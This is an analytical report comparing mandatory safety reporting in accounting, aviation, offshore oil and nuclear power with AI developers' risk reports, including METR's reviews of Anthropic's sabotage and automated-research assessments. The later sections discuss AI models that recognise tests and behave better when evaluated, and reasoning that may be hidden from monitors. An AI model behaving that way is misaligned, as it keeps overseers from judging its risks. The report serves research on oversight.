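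Shroff found that investment changed after new accounting standards, especially where compliance probably required managers to gather new information. The main rival explanation is that loan agreements and bonuses often depend on accounting figures, so a new rule can affect investment even if nobody learns anything. The difference between types of standard supports the learning explanation, but a researcher had to judge which rules were informative. A change in the amount invested also doesn't necessarily mean that investment decisions improved.

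In both cases, any learning came from an analysis the rule required managers to do. SB 53's transparency reports summarise assessments a developer has already made, so on this evidence the developer should learn little from them unless its framework adds a test it wouldn't otherwise run. If an AI company's evaluators preregistered the success rates they expected, the company could use Cheng and colleagues' measure to check whether the predictions improved from one model to the next.

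### Frequent reports and short-term behaviour

Theory suggests that frequent reporting deadlines can discourage managers from gathering information. But the empirical studies mostly test whether frequent reports make managers neglect the long term. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) examines American companies between 1950 and 1970, when they moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times. Companies that began reporting more often cut their investment substantially relative to others. The paper concludes that managers were giving up long-term projects to protect their next results.

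British evidence points the other way. The United Kingdom dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in 2014, seven years after introducing it, according to EIN Presswire's *The End of Quarterly Reporting in the United States?*. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no material effect on investment when the requirement began, and no significant difference after it ended between companies that stopped quarterly reporting and those that continued. Fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped by the end of 2015. British companies could meet the requirement with a short written statement, which puts less pressure on managers than a full set of quarterly figures. That may explain why the two countries' results differ, though the studies are also half a century apart.

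Frequent deadlines could lead AI companies to favour tests that finish quickly. A trial of whether novices can do dangerous laboratory work with a model's help can take months, while a set of written questions takes hours. A team that must send California a summary of internal use every three months might choose the written questions. The British experience suggests that brief updates wouldn't have much effect, so a state could ask for short summaries every quarter and full assessments less often. However, none of these studies measured testing, and findings about delayed factories may not fully apply to delayed experiments.

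### How AI testing differs from accounting

Companies and their auditors share settled accounting standards, so an auditor who finds payments without a second signature can point to the control that failed. AI evaluators haven't agreed on how much elicitation a test needs, so an auditor who thinks ten attempts were too few can't cite a rule that required a hundred. Disputes about severity would also be harder to resolve than those between the managers and auditors in Bedard and Graham's study, who at least shared a definition of a material weakness.

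Accounting also has licensed auditors and a national board that inspects their work, but Carcello told Congress that managers still have considerable influence over which auditor their company hires. He said one large audit firm had promised a prospective client to be "a partner in supporting and helping" it. California's new auditor laws also let AI developers choose their auditors, whereas the plants in the Gujarat experiment were assigned theirs. A cheaper remedy than assigning auditors would be to require the partner in charge to sign each audit by name. Carcello found that British audits improved after this became mandatory.

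Companies must issue a restatement when they find major errors in their published accounts, and investors, lawyers and the SEC all have reasons to look for such errors. AI testing has no equivalent yet. A developer that wrongly reports that its model lacks a dangerous ability may never learn of the mistake, because people who discover the ability don't have to tell the developer. Researchers could create a substitute by retesting models a year after release with the best methods then available, and counting how many of the original claims that a model lacked a dangerous ability still held. Some claims would fail only because elicitation methods had improved, so the researchers would also need to repeat the original tests.

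Accounting is therefore a favourable case for mandatory reporting, yet most of the companies that later had to restate their accounts had given no warning. AI reports have less to support them. Frontier developers have some advantages over the companies in these studies, many of which lacked trained accountants. They are few, rich and closely watched, and they employ many of the people best able to test their models. These advantages make it easier to find a danger, but the companies least likely to report their weaknesses were large and audited by the biggest firms.

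## Accident inquiries, safety cases and confidential reporting

When a company corrects its accounts, outsiders learn that it missed an error but usually not how. After a fatal accident, investigators can often read the internal safety documents and question the people who wrote them. Their reports can show in detail how a compulsory safety assessment failed, but they cover only cases where something went badly wrong.

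### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to design flaws introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

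British military regulations had required safety cases since September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

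According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of them was Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. The Review also found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading them at all.

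The project team then graded the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the team had rated an explosion there "improbable" and should have rated it more likely, which would have led to further action.

According to the Review, the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, since a fleet with a 2 percent chance of such a fire each year would have a 55 percent chance of going 30 years without one. The aircraft and its use had also changed. The permanent refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fuel, dated only from about 1989, and the RAF had flown the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod,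 which the Review says should have been a "wake up call".

The ministry was also under pressure to save money. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness warned of low staffing and declining experience, but the branch responsible for maintaining equipment later sought to cut costs by 20 percent over five years, according to *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems (2009) responded that it had learned from its mistakes in the safety review and had already made improvements.

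The Nimrod safety case was compulsory but not public. Very few of the engineers and aircrew at the fleet's home base knew it existed. Nimrod is good evidence that a legal duty to write a safety document can fail, but weaker evidence about a duty to publish one. Had the safety case been published, an outside critic might well have asked why so many hazards were still open.

### Haddon-Cave's proposed reforms

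Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", because engineers who set out to prove that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. The risk cases would be short and easy to read, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role in writing them. Each aircraft type would have a single risk case, kept up to date throughout its life, and a single register of risks.

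He also wanted the armed services and their regulator to write these documents themselves instead of hiring contractors. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained of consultants who produced huge documents about aircraft they might never have visited. His view is compatible with the evidence for independent checks from Gujarat and from company accounts, because someone who knows the system can write the document and someone else can challenge it. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but it didn't do the reading that the role required.

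Audits can fail in a similar way. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An Illinois auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could make the same mistake.

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a 2013 speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. He also praised the new Military Aviation Authority's work in carrying them out. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors. These are signs of influence, but they don't show that later safety cases found more hazards.

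The Review concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this as support for the view that safety cases are crucial if people use them well. The conclusion is plausible, but it concerns one aircraft and was made with hindsight. Inquiries study failures and have no comparison group. Nobody holds an inquiry when an engineer writing a safety case notices a leaking pipe and has it replaced, or when a careless safety case happens not to be followed by a crash. The Nimrod inquiry therefore can't show how often safety cases fail, or whether the aircraft would have been any safer without one.

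### Tests that leave beliefs unchanged

Rae and Alexander looked for the same problem in other accidents in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). They use the term "probative blindness" when a safety activity gives people more confidence than its evidence about real problems justifies. They chose four disasters in which mistaken beliefs about safety had played a large part, and listed the safety activities described in the official reports and supporting documents.

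They then excluded some activities to rule out other explanations for failure. These were activities that nobody had carried out, that nobody had expected to reveal anything, or that had no link to the cause of the accident. They also excluded cases where people had recognised the danger but not dealt with it. Finally, they coded the passages about the remaining activities and grouped them into themes.

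| Accident | Safety activity | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 battery failures, 2013 | The supplier drove a nail through one battery cell to see whether a short circuit would spread | The test used a development version, below the maximum operating temperature and without fully reproducing the installation |
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig, 2010 | The crew tested whether the cement sealing the well was holding | Rising pressure indicated a leak, but they explained it away and accepted a reading from another pipe |
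| Space shuttle Columbia, 2003 | A briefing before an earlier flight put the chance of foam not coming off one part of the fuel tank at 99 percent | The calculation left out known losses; investigators later put the chance of a loss at about 10 percent |
| Australian home insulation programme, 2009–10 | Officials and consultants held workshops to list the risks | The final list left out training and workplace safety, and four installers later died |

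The battery supplier, like the AI evaluators in the invented example, tested a version that differed from the final product. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, both reviewed the safety analysis for the 787's electrical system, but neither caught the unsupported assumption that a failure in one cell wouldn't spread. Repeated reviews of a document add little if each reviewer relies on the previous review.

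Passing a test is stronger evidence that a product is safe when an unsafe product would be less likely to pass. Suppose a team is 95 percent sure that a product is safe, and a safe product passes the test 99 percent of the time. A pass should raise the team's confidence to only 95.4 percent if an unsafe product would also pass 90 percent of the time, but to 99.5 percent if an unsafe product would pass just 10 percent of the time.

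Rae and Alexander suggest that seven conditions lead to probative blindness. People may already be convinced that the product is safe, want certainty, or care more about complying than learning. They may count a test as a success only if it finds nothing. They may lack the skills for the analysis, work apart from those who design or operate the product, or have no time or money to fix a problem. An AI team testing a model a week before its announced launch could easily face several of these conditions at once.

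Rae and Alexander present these causes as "cautious hypotheses". They accepted the official reports' explanations at face value, and all four cases ended in accidents, so the same conditions may also be common in organisations whose tests work well. They propose studying ordinary safety work by counting how often it leads to a change in design or operations. That would help, but even a good test may change nothing if the product is already safe. Planting a known fault and seeing whether the testers find it would be a more direct check. For example, an AI developer could give its evaluators a model secretly trained to have a dangerous ability.

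Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, explain how a document can make things worse. They call a document an "enabling device" when it lets work start that a contract or rule would otherwise hold up. For example, a builder may need a risk assessment before starting on a site, whether or not the assessment makes the site safer. Once the assessment exists, people may believe they have dealt with the risk.

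Hutchinson and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The document may become more speculative than useful as a working tool, and writing an assumption down can make it seem more real. Producing the document can also make people feel they have dealt with a problem when they haven't, and managers may focus on the document instead of the danger. Their paper is theoretical and reports no dataset, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. But they could also affect SB 53's transparency reports, which a team rushing to launch could come to see as the last item on a checklist.

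Research on the benefits of safety documents is also thin. *Safety Cases* raises the question of how, when and how far safety case methods meet their users' needs, and what research could provide the evidence. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, point to a wider lack of high-quality research on whether safety interventions work.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

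Safety cases had their main success in the North Sea. In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a pump's safety valve, and the night crew restarted the pump without knowing this, partly because the system for passing on written work permits had broken down. After a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, Britain required every offshore operator to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive.

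An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. SB 53 doesn't give California this power of approval over frontier models. The operator must also revise the safety case when conditions change during the installation's working life. The regulator receives the full safety case and workers' safety representatives can see it, but operators don't normally publish it.

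Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. The number of serious oil and gas leaks is more informative, because fewer leaks mean fewer chances of an explosion and a large leak is hard to hide from everyone on a platform. The number that operators report has fallen substantially since the mid-1990s.

However, all British installations came under the new rules at about the same time, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Britain had separately required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines and moved offshore safety to a new regulator. Piper Alpha had also frightened companies, which might have spent more on safety anyway. In the mid-2000s, inspectors found poorly maintained equipment on many installations whose safety cases the regulator had accepted.

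Supporters sometimes contrast Britain with the United States, where regulators didn't require a safety case for Deepwater Horizon. One disaster is weak evidence for that contrast, and the rig did have safety analysis. Rae and Alexander describe a 472-page risk assessment of the control system for its blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency. Analysts hadn't considered the failure that eventually disabled the preventer, in which the drill pipe buckled and became hard to cut.

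The offshore record therefore makes it plausible that safety cases help when a regulator can reject them and companies have to act on them. It gives much less support to a law that only requires companies to write and publish a report.

### Nuclear peer reviews

American nuclear companies went further in keeping assessments private. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team spends about two weeks observing the plant and questioning its workers. It gives its findings to the plant's managers, and INPO grades the plant.

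INPO doesn't publish the grades or the detailed reports, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the grades in setting premiums, so a bad grade can cost a company money even though its customers never see it. Companies also have a reason to press each other to improve, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

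The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) argued that plant staff would speak less freely if their comments might become public. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold INPO reports that a public interest group had requested. INPO had supplied them voluntarily, and the court held that officials could keep such material confidential if its owner wouldn't normally publish it.

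Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the years after INPO was created. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies lose money whenever a reactor stops unexpectedly, so INPO may account for only part of the improvement. Peer review also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO reviewed the plant and the government inspected it.

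AI developers could review one another's testing in the same way, and a visiting evaluator might notice at once that a team's elicitation was poor. But most nuclear companies in 1979 were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, whereas an AI company would be showing a direct rival how it builds and tests its models. It might accept reviewers from a neutral body more readily, but those reviewers would know less about how the leading companies work.

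### Aviation reports and limited immunity

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is designed to get candid reports from individuals. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash after misunderstanding the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning on to other airlines.

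The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would trust the programme more if another organisation received the reports, so NASA took over that job in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, then publish reports in a searchable database and issue warnings about urgent hazards.

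Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This applies only if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally, and had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes, such as flying drunk, are excluded. A pilot who mistakenly enters the wrong altitude therefore has a strong reason to report it.

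The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes under these terms. It is harder to tell how many accidents the reports have prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft warning systems and pilot training have also improved. The number of reports can't be used to measure this either, because it depends on how willing people are to admit mistakes as well as how many they make.

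A similar system for AI could record facts that transparency reports leave out, such as an evaluator's discovery that her team had tested the wrong version of a model. But she would be harder to keep anonymous than a pilot, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes while only a few people may have run a particular test on a particular model. Removing enough detail to protect her could also remove what other companies need to learn.

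### Publicity and candour

The usual argument for confidentiality is that people admit more when the public can't see what they say. Publication made the Wisconsin hospitals more defensive but didn't stop them from acting. None of the evidence from nuclear power or aviation compares what people write privately with what the same people write for publication.

Confidential reports also have fewer readers, and in the Nimrod case those few failed badly. A public report may be read by an engineer at a rival company or a journalist, who has no reason to trust the company that wrote it. If the report goes only to a state office with too few experts, a weak test may go unnoticed for years.

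A report can be confidential without protecting its writer from punishment. The aviation system provides both confidentiality and protection, but a regulator may still shut down a platform because of a confidential safety case. SB 53 keeps developers' summaries of internal use out of public view but gives developers no comparable immunity. A developer may therefore worry less about bad publicity but still fear giving evidence to the attorney general. With broad immunity, however, a company could escape punishment for careless testing by reporting it. The aviation rule limits this by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders.

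The Nimrod Review recommended a "reporting culture", in which people admit problems, and a "just culture", in which managers treat them fairly when they do. But it also publicly criticised ten individuals for their part in the failure. Haddon-Cave thought those ten had done more than make an honest mistake, but a junior engineer deciding whether to report a problem might not be sure of being judged differently.

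Mixed systems try to get candour and outside pressure by giving different information to different readers.

| System | Who gets the full account | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety cases | Regulator and workers' representatives | Usually none of the safety case | Depends on the regulator's skill |
| INPO reviews | Plant managers, with limited access for the government | No plant grades or detailed reports | Outsiders can't judge whether reviewers are too lenient |
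| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Reports without identifying details | Can't measure how common a mistake is |
| EU Code of Practice for AI | AI Office | A summary where necessary to reduce systemic risk | The company may leave bad news out of the summary |

In nuclear power, INPO's peer reviews stay confidential, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission carries out its own inspections and publishes many of the findings. A company that is frank with its peers still can't rely on the confidentiality of those reviews to keep a serious safety violation from the public.

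For AI, the full report could contain test logs, elicitation methods and staff members' doubts. The public summary could give the number of attempts, the dangers the company hadn't tested for and any questions still open. A regulator with access to both could check that the summary was fair. The summary needn't reveal how to misuse a model. A public summary for the Nimrod could have included the fact that 40 percent of the hazards were still open without describing any weakness in the aircraft.

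## AI risk reports: accounts from inside and reviews from outside

AI developers' own risk reports bear more directly on AI testing than evidence from mines, hospitals or aircraft, but they began as voluntary documents. Anthropic wrote a pilot report in the summer of 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, and still calls the policy behind its reports voluntary. The reports can therefore show how writing them and having outsiders review them affects testing, but not how a legal requirement affects it. A company that volunteers probably employs people who want to find problems, so a reluctant company might learn less from the same process.

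### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, each report describes the company's models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include every model that the public can use, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered, either from misalignment (pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) or from automating research. This goes further than SB 53, which keeps summaries of internal use confidential.

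Each report must describe how a model could cause a catastrophe, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk. The policy also requires Anthropic to explain where its practice has departed from what it described in its previous report. This comparison could expose a weakened safeguard or test.

Anthropic's policy lets the company choose its tests, though it used to be more specific. The first version, from 2023, set figures such as using 1 percent of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort a realistic adversary would make, because specific methods go out of date. An auditor with access to the records could have checked the 1 percent figure, but would have to rely on opinion to decide whether a test matches an adversary's effort.

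Anthropic may redact a report to obey the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a minimally redacted version. Employees are a useful audience because some of them will know whether a description of a test is accurate.

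The commitment to outside review is much weaker. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if it has heavily redacted a report and the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Below the threshold, review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for one.

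Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that a model hasn't, it avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

When a formal review takes place, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved must have no close personal ties to its staff. They see almost everything, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. Like the audits in Illinois, this check does not cover the substance of the assessments.

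### Rushed tests in 2024

The policy's early history offers some evidence about reporting deadlines. The first version required a round of tests every three months. In an October 2024 self-review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round three days late and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the policy's change log, it adds that the shorter interval had pushed teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

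This is what the theory of frequent reporting would predict, although a company that missed a deadline has an obvious reason to blame the deadline. Anthropic also admitted in the self-review that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. This admission is more persuasive because the company gained nothing from it. Anthropic said it had begun tracking such gaps systematically.

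Anthropic's staff had already recorded the missing techniques in an internal report, so the company didn't discover the gap by writing for the public. Outsiders learned of it through publication, and the company used its self-review to promise a remedy. Anthropic judged there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, but outsiders had no second set of tests to check that judgement against.

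### Karnofsky's account from inside

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, the evaluation nonprofit, to develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. Anthropic released the new version in February 2026, and the same day Karnofsky published a long personal account of what the old one had done well and badly.

His main example of a benefit dates from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced protections it calls ASL-3. By then, it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed the protections met its standard.

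Karnofsky, who worked on that report, found that writing it forced the company to gather information from many sources. He thought this left Anthropic much better able to see its biggest weaknesses and the most important parts of its argument. Later, when staff discussed changing how the classifiers worked or exempting a customer from them, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

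This supports two of the proposed benefits of reporting: bringing scattered evidence together and creating a record that discourages backsliding. However, Karnofsky doesn't name a weakness that the writing exposed or a change that staff abandoned because they would have to explain it. His examples also concern safeguards, and don't show that anyone tested the models' abilities more thoroughly.

The exercise seems to have missed an important gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic revealed in its August 2026 risk report that the classifiers hadn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people rate or correct a model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the protections began, until April 2026, and Anthropic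 missed it in its February 2026 risk report. A writer who listed every route to the models and asked whether the classifiers were running on each one would probably have found it.

Karnofsky also describes a harmful effect of the old policy. If a model had crossed certain thresholds for weapons or automated research, Anthropic would have had to protect it against theft by state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that quickly without pausing or drastically slowing development. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result.

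The rewritten policy removes most of the implied commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. A risk report now describes the level of risk, whatever it is, and the chief executive and another senior officer normally decide how to respond. Karnofsky expects this to make honest reports easier to write.

He was in a position to feel the pressure he describes, and the admission is awkward for his employer. But he had argued for about a year that Anthropic should change the policy, and the pressure was one of his main reasons. A reader could accept his whole account of the pressure and still prefer a different remedy, such as having outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. His testimony is good evidence that staff felt the pressure, but weak evidence about whether it affected any result.

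The economic models predict much the same pressure on a firm that expects to lose money from a bad result. In Karnofsky's account, though, the fear was more about what the finding would trigger than about publishing it. SB 53 may strengthen this effect because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that wrote an automatic pause into its framework would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which gives it a reason to leave the pause out.

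Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the new policy forces a risk report to be good. He relies on committed employees and on outsiders who compare different companies' reports. He also thinks the threshold for mandatory outside review should ideally be lower, and attributes its level partly to a lack of time to refine it.

### METR's first two reviews

Anthropic gave METR access to unpublished material, which let it go further than most outside reviewers can. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had rated this risk very low but not negligible. METR agreed that it was low, and judged the redactions in Anthropic's report justified on balance.

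METR's main criticism concerned how much Anthropic could learn by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that the company hadn't specified which tasks it meant, and that simple reasoning, such as recognising a test, might never appear in the written text. Anthropic might therefore have been too confident that its monitoring would catch misbehaviour. METR also recommended further tests and made suggestions about tracking incidents.

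Both organisations revised their documents during the review. Those revisions may have removed some weak arguments before publication, in which case the published criticisms understate what the review achieved. METR's staff acknowledged that they had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that their methods wouldn't have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), followed in March and assessed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic had explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It had therefore promised sabotage reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

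METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was most concerned about evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when tested would appear safer than it is. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which is useful evidence about the quality of the tests.

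METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. A review that arrives after release can still correct the argument, but it comes too late to improve the decision to launch.

### A survey of 16 employees

The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), examined the claim in February's company-wide risk report that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

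Anthropic treated AI research as the field where warning signs would appear first, and claimed that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests of autonomous work could no longer support that claim because its models had reached the top of the scale, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. Even if all 16 employees had put it at 40 percent, they would have unanimously answered "unlikely", so a unanimous "unlikely" would not show that the risk was very low.

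Five of the 16 didn't choose that answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message, then explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never given a direct answer to the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing answer.

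METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. The follow-up messages, which it classed as a minor issue, may have distorted the result more. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, so any change of mind could only lower that number. Suppose that 20% of people would switch sides if asked to reconsider, whatever their first answer. Following up with the five would reduce their number to four. Following up with all 16 would raise it to about six (5 × 0.8 + 11 × 0.2 = 6.2). METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

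The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the next level of protections, and employees read in the introduction that the results would be a main input in deciding whether that level applied. A heading above the key question described capabilities that the company didn't expect to see. Based on its own randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of employees' guesses about the most a model they had hardly used could do with better elicitation.

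Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI progress could accelerate enormously without any model fully replacing the research staff. AI systems could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for the first step, the claim that AI research would give earlier warning than fields such as cybersecurity or biology.

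METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the risk report's evidence alone, so a company can reach a correct conclusion even when its testing is poor.

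Anyone could have criticised the survey for having 16 respondents, and Anthropic had disclosed the five follow-ups in the model's system card. But METR learned of the unanswered question only through correspondence with Anthropic. This is the clearest case in the three reviews of an error that publication alone wouldn't have exposed.

METR's work took about seven weeks, from March 6 to April 27. It showed Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days and a draft in mid-April. METR's original review assessed the report as it stood, while an updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements.

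Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, though it made no redactions. METR was free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. This weakens the veto, but reviewers who know that a company can suppress their work may still soften it in advance. METR wants companies to control only the redaction of sensitive information in future, and the current version of Anthropic's policy promises this to formal reviewers.

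### What Anthropic did next

How much these reviews helped testing depends on what Anthropic did afterwards. METR wrote its updated review before the corrections appeared, so it shows what Anthropic was expected to do but can't confirm that Anthropic did it. In any case, both corrections would have improved only the report's wording.

Anthropic continued the survey. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, has a section on internal survey results, followed by examples of where the model fell short of the company's researchers. Anthropic had given METR similar examples for Opus 4.6 in private. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports further tests of automated research and concludes that the model didn't go beyond the company's most capable model. That conclusion depends on how well Anthropic had assessed the stronger model.

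The August risk report contains more substantial changes, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary by a writer who follows AI companies closely. Anthropic added a test called CoBench, in which the model has to identify the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 54.8 percent of them, its successor Mythos 5 on 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model known as Model 2 on 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

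CoBench is better evidence than the survey because its score can rise gradually, and outsiders will notice if Anthropic changes the 85 percent figure, which it published before any model reached it. But diagnosing an old problem is only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic also removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers that model's score in particular. Some of Model 2's eight-point lead over it may come from this.

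Anthropic also interviewed people about whether AI was speeding up work in other fields, including robotics, biotechnology and energy. The interviews are relevant to METR's complaint about the first step of the argument, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for robotics, a 10 percent speed-up, came from one person.

| What METR asked for | What later Anthropic documents show |
|---|---|
| A correct count of the survey answers | METR expected the correction, but its review can't confirm it |
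| Lower answer options, more respondents and neutral wording | Anthropic kept consulting staff; Mowshowitz's account doesn't give the options, number or wording |
| A reason to treat AI research as the early warning for other fields | Interviews about other fields, some of them with very few people |
| Evidence beyond the survey | CoBench, published examples of shortcomings and continued tracking of AI progress |

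METR had suggested indicators that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms or spending on research. Mowshowitz describes tracking based on an index of what finished models can do, which would show an acceleration later. He also writes that substantial numbers of the engineers surveyed now think AI could replace junior employees within several months. Without the number of respondents or the survey's wording, nobody can properly compare this with February's result. A larger sample is feasible, at least across several employers, since METR questioned 349 technical staff about their use of AI tools between February and April 2026.

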